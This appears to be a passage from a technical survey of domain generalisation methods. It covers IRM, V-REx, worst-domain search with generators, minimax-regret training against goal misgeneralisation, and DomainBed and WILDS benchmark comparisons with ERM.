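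For example, take two environmental features with unit noise. Their means are $(2, 1)$ times the label $\pm1$ in one domain and $(1, 2)$ times the label in the other. Each feature's mean changes between domains, but the mean of their sum is 3 times the label in both. The sum therefore appears invariant, and adding it to the invariant features lowers the training risk. A third domain with means of $(2, 2)$ times the label would show that the sum isn't invariant, because its mean there would be 4 times the label. With hundreds of environmental features, IRM could need hundreds of domains.

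The non-linear case is worse, because a network can behave differently in different regions of the input space. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and acts like ERM everywhere else. When there are many environmental features, almost all the training data lie within a limited distance of their domain's mean; with 100 such features, the share outside this region can be as small as about four in a million. The predictor therefore has almost no IRM penalty, but in a distant test domain it acts like ERM on nearly every input. If the correlations reverse strongly enough there, its error exceeds 97%. The same argument applies to V-REx, since the predictor's risks are almost equal across the training domains.

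The construction proves that the penalties allow such a predictor, but it does not show that training will find it. It also requires the test data to lie in a different region from the training data. On Coloured MNIST, every combination of shape and colour occurs in all three domains, so a network cannot treat the test domain as a separate region.

### Noise that differs between domains

V-REx assumes that a good predictor can have the same risk everywhere. An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what happens when it cannot:

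$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1,\qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_0,\qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

The variance of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, and the variance of $\varepsilon_2$ is always 1. The causal predictor, $\hat Y = X_1$, has risks of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $\hat Y = X_2$, whose risk is 1 in both domains. This predictor relies entirely on an effect of the label, so an intervention on $X_2$ can make its error arbitrarily large. ERM gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 15/16, and the V-REx penalty moves this coefficient towards 1 when it should be 0. IRM's condition correctly rejects $\hat Y = X_2$ and accepts $X_1$, since regressing the label on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains.

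In simulations based on this example, Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx performed poorly whenever the noise in the label differed between domains. One could try to fix this by subtracting a baseline from each domain's risk before comparing them. Subtracting the noise variances would work here, because the causal predictor would then have an adjusted risk of zero in both domains. Using regret, which subtracts the lowest achievable risk in each domain, would not work. The best predictor in each domain uses $X_2$, so the lowest achievable risks are about 0.91 and 0.95, and the causal predictor's regrets are still very unequal, at about 9.1 and 19.0. The right baseline is the noise that remains given the causes, which the analyst cannot calculate without knowing the causes. Krueger and colleagues describe the fair comparison of risks across domains with different noise as an unsolved problem.

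### The cost in average risk

A penalty can also raise the risk on ordinary data without any benefit. On Coloured MNIST, ignoring colour raises the average training error from 15% to 25%. It reduces error only in domains where colour matches the label less than 75% of the time. If every future domain resembled the training domains, ERM would be the better choice.

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, argue that this loss of accuracy on familiar domains explains many disappointing results. They cite a comparison of ERM with CORAL, a method that penalises differences between the features of different domains, on nine problems with real changes of domain. CORAL had the smaller gap between familiar and new domains on seven of the problems. Yet ERM was more accurate on the new domains in seven of the nine, because CORAL had lost so much accuracy on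 the familiar ones.

Their remedy is to minimise the penalty only among predictors that already minimise the average training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta').$$

Large networks have many such minimisers, so the penalty can still affect which one is selected. Since finding a global minimum is unrealistic, the algorithm aims for a stationary point of the average loss $L$. At step $t$, it picks the update that most reduces the penalty while staying within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ of the ERM gradient. Early updates can therefore favour the penalty, but later ones approach ordinary ERM. To keep the computation manageable, the algorithm keeps the size of each parameter's gradient and chooses only its sign. Sener and Koltun report improvements for three penalties, including V-REx.

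The method's scope excludes problems where good performance on the training domains conflicts with good performance on new ones. Coloured MNIST is such a problem. The shape rule does not minimise the average training loss, so the constraint rules it out however large its advantage in the test domain. The method suits cases where one predictor can do well in every domain, but it gives up the protection against reversed correlations that IRM and V-REx were designed to provide.

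*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to learning representations without labels. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor restricted to stable features gives up useful information in every domain. Colour is informative even in the Coloured MNIST test domain, where a predictor that used the reversed correlation could reach 90% accuracy.

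MaskGen, a method from Diaz and colleagues, outlines organs and other structures in three-dimensional medical scans. It gives the network both the raw scan and stable features from a separate, fixed model, and randomly hides some of these inputs during training. Because the raw scan is sometimes hidden, the network must learn to use the stable features too. Diaz and colleagues report strong gains across changes of hospital, scanner type and disease severity. In their tests, the stable features alone were no better than raw scans with extensive data augmentation, which trains on artificially altered copies of the scans.

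Unlike IRM and V-REx, MaskGen needs no domain labels. Its theory shows only that the trained network cannot ignore the stable features altogether, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. On Coloured MNIST, a network could meet this condition by using shape when the colour is hidden and colour whenever it is visible, and it would still be wrong on 90% of the test images.

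## Searching for the worst domain with a generator

IRM and V-REx penalise differences between the training domains but do not construct new ones. Another approach is to build a *generator*, a model that produces data from new domains, and search it for the domain where the predictor does worst.

Suppose that setting $e$ of the generator produces domain $D_e$, and that the search returns the setting $\hat e$. If all the domains that the generator can produce belong to the family $\mathcal{U}$, then

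$$R_{D_{\hat e}}(f) \;\le\; \max_e R_{D_e}(f) \;\le\; \max_{D\in\mathcal{U}} R_D(f).$$

The risk on the domain found is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case risk. One bad domain shows that a predictor can fail, but finding none does not show that the predictor is safe, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum or the generator may be unable to produce the worst domains. If the generator produces data that could never occur in a real domain, even the lower bound is invalid.

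### Learned transformations between domains

Hospitals stain tissue samples differently, so the same kind of cell can have different colours in their images. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, describe such changes by a function $G$. They assume that the inputs in domain $e$ are distributed like $G(X, e)$, where $X$ is an underlying input and $e$ is a code for the domain. They also assume that the transformation preserves the probability of each label:

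$$P(Y^e = y \mid X^e = G(x,e)) = P(Y = y \mid X = x).$$

A hospital with a higher rate of cancer violates these assumptions.

Under them, the worst-case problem is to minimise the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(G(X,e)), Y)]$ over all $e$. If a predictor gives the same output for $x$ and $G(x,e)$ in every domain, its risk is the same everywhere and the maximum disappears. Among such invariant predictors, the problem becomes

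$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x) = f(G(x,e)) \ \text{ for almost every } x \text{ and every } e.$$

This is an ordinary average loss, but with a constraint for every possible domain, of which there may be infinitely many.

Exact invariance can be much stricter than the worst-case problem requires. Suppose the underlying input is a number drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, the label is its sign, and each domain adds a constant of at most 0.1 in either direction. A classifier that predicts the sign of the number it observes is wrong at most 5% of the time in any domain. But an invariant classifier must give the same label to any two inputs less than 0.1 apart. Small steps connect all the inputs, so the classifier must give them all the same label and is wrong half the time.

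Robey and colleagues therefore relax the constraint. They require only that $L_e(f)$, the average distance between the predictions for $X$ and $G(X,e)$, is at most $\gamma$ in every domain. If the distance is 1 when the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise, the sign classifier in the example satisfies the relaxed constraint with $\gamma = 0.05$.

For a network with parameters $\theta$ and a finite list of training domains, they then solve a dual problem. Up to scaling, it is

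$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_\theta\ R(\theta) + \sum_{e}\lambda_e\,\big(L_e(\theta) - \gamma\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda_e$ grows while domain $e$ violates its limit and shrinks once the limit is met. The paper bounds the difference between the optimal values of the computed problem and the exactly constrained one. The bound is tighter when $\gamma$ is smaller, the network is more flexible and there are more examples. It has no term for the number of training domains, although the computed problem enforces constraints only for those domains. It also compares optimal values, so it does not directly bound a trained network's risk at a new hospital.

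The true $G$ is usually unknown. Robey and colleagues approximate it with an image-translation network trained on the available domains, which separates the content of an image from a code for its style and can combine the content with a new code. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random style code for every image in the batch and generate a new version of the image.
2. Measure the average distance $\hat L$ between the predictions for the original and generated images.
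3. Update the classifier to reduce its average loss plus $\lambda \hat L$.
4. Replace $\lambda$ by $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat L - \gamma)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

This algorithm draws styles at random rather than searching for the worst domain, and it uses one multiplier for all of them. It therefore limits the average change in predictions, so a rare style that changes many predictions may have little influence.

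### Gains from the learned transformations

The table gives test accuracies in per cent. Camelyon17 contains images of possibly cancerous tissue from several hospitals, FMoW contains aerial photographs, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The last two rows average over the choice of test domain.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 73.3 | 60.9 | 94.8 |
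| FMoW | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| Coloured MNIST | 36.7 | 40.3 | 68.5 |
| PACS | 83.0 | 81.5 | 85.6 |

The large gain on Camelyon17 is plausible because the learned model varies colour and brightness, which also differ between the hospitals. When Robey and colleagues replaced the learned transformations with standard random changes to the images, the method still did well, though slightly less so. Some of the gain therefore does not depend on the learned generator. On PACS, most of the improvement came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 85.2%, while accuracy on paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.6%.

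Coloured MNIST violates the method's assumptions because the colour depends on the label. The method still works there because the generator can turn a red 5 into a green 5, so the constraint discourages using colour. In the test domain with the reversed correlation, ERM reached 10.0% accuracy. Training by ERM on the generated images raised this to 22.5%, and penalising changed predictions with a fixed weight raised it to 27.2%. The full method, with its adjustable multiplier, reached 63.5%. In another domain, the fixed weight did better, with 73.7% against the full method's 68.4%.

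### Searching the domains that a causal diagram allows

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* searches for the worst domain in a family of target domains. The analyst supplies a causal diagram and marks the mechanisms that may differ between each training domain and the target. All other mechanisms must be the same in both. The family contains every target domain consistent with these restrictions and the training data.

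When all the variables are discrete, we can describe this family exactly. Suppose a binary input $X$ influences a binary label $Y$, and hidden causes may influence both. Whatever the hidden causes are, they only determine the value of $X$ and which of four rules sets $Y$: always 0, always 1, copy $X$ or reverse $X$. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of value and rule, therefore describe a domain completely. In the paper's example with two training domains, the risk and the constraints are linear in these probabilities, so linear programming finds the worst target domain.

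This description soon becomes too large. A binary variable with $k$ binary causes has $2^{2^k}$ possible rules, which is 256 for three causes and more than four billion for five. The paper therefore represents each mechanism by a neural network that takes the variable's causes and random noise as inputs. Domains that share a mechanism use the same network parameters for it. Gradient ascent then adjusts the target's networks to increase the classifier's risk, while a term in the objective keeps the models of the training domains close to their data. If the training data determine part of the target distribution, the method estimates that part beforehand and leaves it fixed.

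### The classifier that reached 90% error

The paper tests this search on a simulated problem with ten binary causes, a label $Y$ and two other variables, $W$ and $Z$. The label is 1 if an odd number of the causes equal 1, but a hidden variable $U$ reverses it in 20% of cases. $W$ copies $U$ with occasional errors. $Z$ copies the label in 90% of cases and $W$ in the rest. The mechanisms for the causes and for $W$ may change in the target domain.

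| Inputs used | Error, first training domain | Error, second training domain | Worst error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 90% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The equations imply an error of 2% rather than 4% in the second entry of the first row. The classifier with the lowest training error uses $W$ to infer whether $U$ has reversed the label. This is accurate when $W$ closely matches $U$, but the search finds a domain where the relation is mostly reversed. The classifier based on $Z$ does well, even though $Z$ is an effect of the label, because the mechanism that generates $Z$ does not change.

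The equations also show that the search did not reach the true maximum. $W$ could be the opposite of $U$ in almost every case, which would make the first classifier almost always wrong. If all ten causes were also almost always 0, $W$ would almost always differ from the label, and $Z$ would then be wrong in nearly 10% of cases, twice the reported worst case. The ranking of the three classifiers stays the same, but the reported figures are lower bounds on worst-case error. The paper proves that its method gives a tight upper bound with unlimited data, but the proof requires the optimisation to find a global maximum.

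On Coloured MNIST, the paper lets only the choice of colour change. Let $r(c, y)$ be a classifier's error rate on images with colour $c$ and label $y$. The worst domain gives every image with label $y$ the colour on which the classifier errs more often, so the worst-case error is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_c\ r(c,y).$$

A classifier that uses only colour has a worst-case error of 100%, while one that uses only shape stays at 25%. The neural search found errors of about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than chance. The usual test domain, where colour matches the label 10% of the time, is one member of this family and need not be the worst for a given classifier.

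### Retraining against the domains found

The search can also guide training. A second algorithm, *causal robust optimisation*, starts from an arbitrary classifier and repeats four steps:

1. Search for the classifier's worst target domain.
2. Generate data from this domain and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its largest risk over the collection, as in group DRO.
4. Search again, and stop if the new worst risk exceeds the largest risk in the collection by no more than a tolerance $\delta$.

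On Coloured MNIST, the first generated domain associated green almost perfectly with one label, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The second domain reversed the association. Training on both made colour useless, and the next classifier reached a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let $\hat f$ be the final classifier and $f^*$ the one with the smallest worst-case risk. Retraining minimises the largest risk over the collected domains, so the largest risk of $\hat f$ on those domains is no higher than that of $f^*$, and therefore no higher than the worst-case risk of $f^*$. When the algorithm stops, the worst-case risk of $\hat f$ is at most $\delta$ above its largest risk on the collected domains, so it is within $\delta$ of the optimum. If the search can miss the true maximum by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens to $\delta +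 \eta$. The proof also assumes that retraining finds an exact minimum, which can be computationally hard even for a known list of domains.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison with ERM, group DRO and IRM is not quite fair, because only the new method receives the causal diagram. Drawing that diagram is also the main practical obstacle. An analyst may be able to do it for a few clinical measurements, but the paper concedes that it is difficult for text and images.

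### Environments that are hard but solvable

A similar search can train agents. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward, called the *return*. The domains are environments, such as mazes with different walls, and a low return corresponds to a high risk. The standard method, *domain randomisation*, trains the agent on randomly drawn environments.

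An adversary that searches for the environment with the lowest return has an easy solution: it can wall off the goal. The agent then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Regret avoids this, because in an unsolvable maze the best achievable return is also zero. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use this idea in a method called PAIRED. Since the best achievable return is unknown, they train a second agent to estimate it:

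$$\text{estimated regret} = \text{return of the second agent} - \text{return of the first agent}.$$

The adversary and the second agent learn to increase this difference, and the first agent learns to reduce it. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest mazes that only the second agent can solve. As the first agent improves, the adversary has to make the mazes harder.

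Dennis and colleagues prove that the first agent minimises worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the second agent jointly play their best response, though training may not reach one. They tested PAIRED on human-designed mazes, with 50 trials per maze. In one, called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the lowest-return adversary and 0% for domain randomisation. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two methods never succeeded.

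### Goal misgeneralisation and rare environments

An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. It may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study whether minimising worst-case regret prevents this.

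Their first theorem concerns average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and the substitute goal conflict in a share $\alpha$ of training environments. A policy that pursues the substitute then has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the optimum. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may therefore produce this policy. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, but after deployment the goals conflict in 90% of environments, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each. Its average return after deployment is then more than 0.45 below the optimum.

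The second theorem concerns worst-case regret. If the agent can observe its whole environment, a single policy can act optimally in every environment, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment, and therefore under any mixture of environments. If the adversary misses the maximum regret by up to $\eta$, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$. The bound can be even weaker if the agent sees only part of its environment. Both theorems assume that the reward is correct even in rare environments.

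Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner during training. In the second, it was usually on a dish during training, and the test mazes separated the cheese from the dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, while the test mazes had ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wasted time. They varied the share of conflicting mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

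Domain randomisation needed about 10% conflicting mazes to learn the intended goal in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. The regret-based methods kept a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of them learned the intended goal with 1% conflicting mazes. The strongest version also edited mazes from its collection and used the exact best return, computed by a separate algorithm. It learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every share of conflicting mazes above zero.

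When the original training mazes included no conflicting mazes, the result depended on which edits the generator could make. The edits in the main experiments moved walls or the mouse's starting position, for example, but never separated the cheese from the corner or the dish, so the search had no conflicting mazes to find. A further experiment allowed edits that could create such mazes, and the method could then prevent goal misgeneralisation.

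The results also depend on how regret is estimated. Outside a simulation, the exact best return is usually unknown, so a practical version of the method used the highest return the agent had earned in each maze. In the task with keys and chests, an agent rarely earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the method underestimates the best return and therefore the regret. The editing version with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation there, because it drew training away from the mazes where the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

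## Surrogates against average training on held-out domains

Researchers who propose a surrogate usually run the first tests themselves, and they differ in which networks they use and how carefully they tune the competing methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM, group DRO and IRM, under identical conditions. Its software, DomainBed, became a standard benchmark for prediction on unseen domains.

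### An equal tuning budget

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two are artificial: Coloured MNIST, with three domains, and Rotated MNIST, whose six domains turn the digits by 0 to 75 degrees. The domains of PACS and Office-Home are mostly visual styles, such as photographs and clip art. VLCS combines four photo collections, Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations, and DomainNet has six domains. The procedure for each method and dataset has four steps:

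1. Hide one domain and keep the others for training.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the strength of the penalty, and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.

The score is the average over all choices of the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their standard errors include variation from the random search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

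No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. With validation images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, reached 67.2%. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, so earlier papers probably compared their methods with an unnecessarily weak baseline.

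The first release of DomainBed did not include V-REx, but Krueger and colleagues report V-REx results on the same benchmark. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 85.7 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 84.4 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 85.8 |

Neither penalty differs clearly from ERM on either dataset. In the original experiments on Coloured MNIST, both had beaten ERM by about 50 points.

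### Choosing settings without the test domain

Part of this reversal comes from the rule for choosing among the 20 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. The first chooses the network with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain resembles them. The second omits each training domain in turn, finds the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains come from the same meta-distribution. The third uses validation images from the test domain itself and limits each method to 20 evaluations on them. Nobody could apply this rule before deployment, so it serves only as a reference.

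| Dataset | Validation data | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | Omitted training domain | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| PACS | Training domains | 85.7 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| PACS | Omitted training domain | 83.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| PACS | Test domain | 87.1 | 84.6 | 87.2 |

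On Coloured MNIST, IRM matches ERM under the first rule and beats it by 12 points under the third. When the domain with the reversed correlation is held out, a classifier that uses colour scores 85% on the validation images, while one that uses shape scores 75%. The first rule therefore works against any method that ignores colour, and it tends to reject the networks in which IRM's penalty has worked.

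Omitting a training domain does not solve the problem when there are only two, because the rule can then favour settings under which the network barely learns. Suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first domain and 10% in the second. A network that learns to rely on colour in the first domain is right 10% of the time in the second, and one that learns the reversed relationship in the second is right 20% of the time in the first. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% in both. This may be why all three methods do so badly under the rule.

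On PACS, IRM scores lower than ERM even with test-domain validation. With the same validation method, IRM averages slightly higher over all seven datasets, 69.2% against 68.9%, but this lead comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Any such rule, like the choice of a family of domains, needs an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

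### What an average over domains hides

The DomainBed score is an average, so it does not measure worst-case risk and can mislead, as Coloured MNIST shows. In its three domains, colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images. If the 10% domain is held out, a classifier that minimises the average training error uses colour and is right 10% of the time. If either of the others is held out, the training data include the 10% domain, so colour matches the label in only about half of the pooled images. The classifier then uses shape and is right 75% of the time. The average over the three domains is 53%, close to the 52% in the table. Random guessing would score 50% in every domain, which is almost as good on average and far better than 10% in the worst domain.

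A different network produces each of the separate accuracies, so the lowest is not a worst-case accuracy either. There are also few of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, points out that five of the DomainBed datasets have only four or six domains, too few for a meaningful comparison of performance in the tail. It reports a higher average for quantile risk minimisation than for ERM on these datasets, but warns that comparing averages alone can mislead.

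*FML-bench* (2026) includes a task in which AI research agents try to improve on ERM on Coloured MNIST. The instructions are to raise average accuracy on unseen domains while maintaining accuracy on the training domains. These goals conflict when the hidden domain is the reversed one, because ignoring colour lowers accuracy on the training domains.

### Worst regions and subgroups in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras and users. Three are evaluated on the worst subgroup or region, and a fourth on the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. The table shows these four and two that are evaluated on averages. All figures are accuracies in per cent except those for PovertyMap, which are correlations between predicted and actual wealth.

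| Dataset | Measure | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Worst subgroup | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Worse of urban and rural areas | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon reviews | User at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Average, new hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Average, new batches of cell images | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |

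Of the ten datasets, group DRO and IRM beat ERM only on CivilComments, where every test group also occurs in the training data. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain from IRM to their implementation, which sampled minority groups more often, rather than to the IRM penalty.

The largest training risk can fail as a surrogate even when the measure is a worst case, as it does on FMoW. The task is to classify land use in aerial images, and the test images come from the same regions as the training images but from later years. Koh and colleagues found that the gap between regions appears only when the years also change, so the training risks give group DRO little indication of which region will later be the worst.

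A low worst-group accuracy can also reflect noise that no training method could remove. Koh and colleagues considered a dataset of police stops in New York, with the task of predicting whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location, but training specifically on the worst groups did not reduce the differences. They left it out of the benchmark and suggested that its records are noisier for some groups. Measuring regret instead of accuracy would subtract such noise.

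The WILDS and DomainBed results also differ on which validation data works better. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose settings on separate validation domains, such as a further set of cameras, and this worked at least as well as validating on the training domains. In DomainBed, the training domains worked better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. One can predict fairly well what a new camera will be like from two hundred others, but can learn little about sketches from photographs and cartoons.

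### Pretraining and unseen domains

Larger pretrained models have since raised accuracy on DomainBed far more than the choice of penalty did. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. With the large version, ERM on a single linear layer reached 98.6% on PACS. Giving the classifier information about the domain added 0.4 points with a small version and nothing with the large one.

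However, sketches and cartoons are hardly unseen domains for a model trained on the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP only on natural images and found that it did much worse on drawings and other renditions. The original model's success therefore seems to come from having seen many such images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise argues that the standard benchmarks are too easy for large models.

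In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started several methods from the same CLIP model and tested them on five DomainBed datasets. They split the test images by how closely CLIP had matched each image to its correct label before any further training. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The figures for all images include some that the researchers left out of the split, mostly because their labels were wrong.

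| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Parameter averaging | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Further training by ERM lowered accuracy by six points, apparently because the network lost useful features. Parameter averaging takes the mean of the network's parameters over the later steps of training, and CLIPood keeps the parameters and outputs close to those of the original CLIP. Both beat ERM on all five datasets. Neither penalises differences between domains, and CORAL, which does, scored slightly below ERM. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended, so the methods were not tuned equally. On poorly matched images,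 even the best methods scored almost 20 points below training that included the test domain.

### Recent claims to beat ERM

Reported gains over ERM often depend on the baseline. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM and IB-ERM, a method that discourages features from carrying more information than the task requires. On Terra Incognita, the published accuracies are 56.4% for IB-ERM and 46.1% for ERM, but the reruns gave 50.3% and 49.0%, reducing IB-ERM's lead from 10.3 points to 1.3. The two ERM figures differ by 2.9 points, more than the 1.8-point improvement over earlier methods that *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports on the same dataset.

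Some penalties have a small advantage. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists averages over four DomainBed datasets with ResNet-50: 59.8% for ERM, 52.2% for IRM and 60.8% for Fishr, which penalises differences between domains in the variance of the gradients. Fishr is ahead of ERM on all four datasets, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on two. Replacing ResNet-50 with a newer network, DeiT-S, raises the ERM average to 61.9%.

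A gain can also disappear when the whole network is trainable. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of two to four points on three datasets for a causal method that works on fixed image features. When the researchers trained the whole network and held out the PACS photographs, the method reached 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

The strongest evidence for specialised methods comes from other kinds of data. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. Three of the eight specialised methods had higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, although the researchers conclude that such methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none is consistently the best.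 One of the three, JAT, trains its features so that a second network cannot tell the domains apart, and it beat ERM by 0.5 to 4.1 points. Another, MOOSA, beat ERM by 1.0 to 8.3 points. It adds tasks such as predicting one type of input from another and does not penalise differences between domains.

The largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults under four operating conditions, where ERM averaged 69.9% accuracy and MOOSA 78.2%. In the hardest condition, ERM reached 42.3% and MOOSA 51.1%, so MOOSA was still wrong nearly half the time despite its higher average. A network trained on that condition reached 99.8%.

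In medical imaging, data augmentation has beaten ERM consistently. Diaz and colleagues compared methods for outlining structures in scans on six datasets, each with a different change between training and test data. An existing method that combines random image filters with spatial mixing beat ERM on all six, by 1 to 25 points on the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 100. The filters alone did worse than ERM on three. Such augmentation succeeds only if the artificial changes resemble the real ones, so it too depends on an assumption about the family of domains.

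Some large gains come from an easier problem, in which the learner sees unlabelled data from the test domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements over ERM of 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 6.6 on Coloured MNIST. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, use unlabelled test images to decide which training domains the test domain resembles, then combine the classifiers from those domains. They report gains on FMoW and iWildCam and argue that a single invariant predictor is too restrictive when the relation between features and label changes with the domain.

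### Competing explanations

One explanation is that most benchmarks do not need invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, in all their datasets except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, the correct label for a drawing of a dog is "dog" in every domain. Krueger and colleagues point out that penalties that only promote invariant prediction, such as IRM's, should not be expected to help here, because the full image already has the same relation to the label in every domain.

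Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on new ones, which should not happen if the models relied on harmful spurious features. The paper concludes that these benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test. A high average can also conceal such shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that widely used benchmarks contain coherent subsets of images where this correlation does not hold.

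This explains the PACS results well, but it does not show that the penalties would succeed on a better benchmark. Coloured MNIST has the kind of shift the penalties target, and they still only match ERM when researchers choose the settings without using the test domain.

The small number of domains in DomainBed is a plausible reason why surrogates fail to beat ERM there, since IRM can need more training domains than there are unstable features. But it cannot fully explain the failure, because IRM and group DRO also fail to beat ERM on the WILDS datasets with thousands of domains. Which domains the learner sees may matter more than how many. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Coloured MNIST. The worst accuracy stayed far below the median when colour had its usual relation to the label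 in the new domain, but the gap became much smaller when that relation was reversed, as in the hardest domain.

The penalties may also be poor surrogates, even when a theorem appears to support them. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) adopts a penalty from earlier work and justifies it with an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between domains in the network's feature space. But the bound is the sum of the penalty and other non-negative terms, one of which is the diameter of that space. That distance can never exceed the diameter, so the inequality would hold whatever the penalty was and does not explain why the method might work well in experiments.

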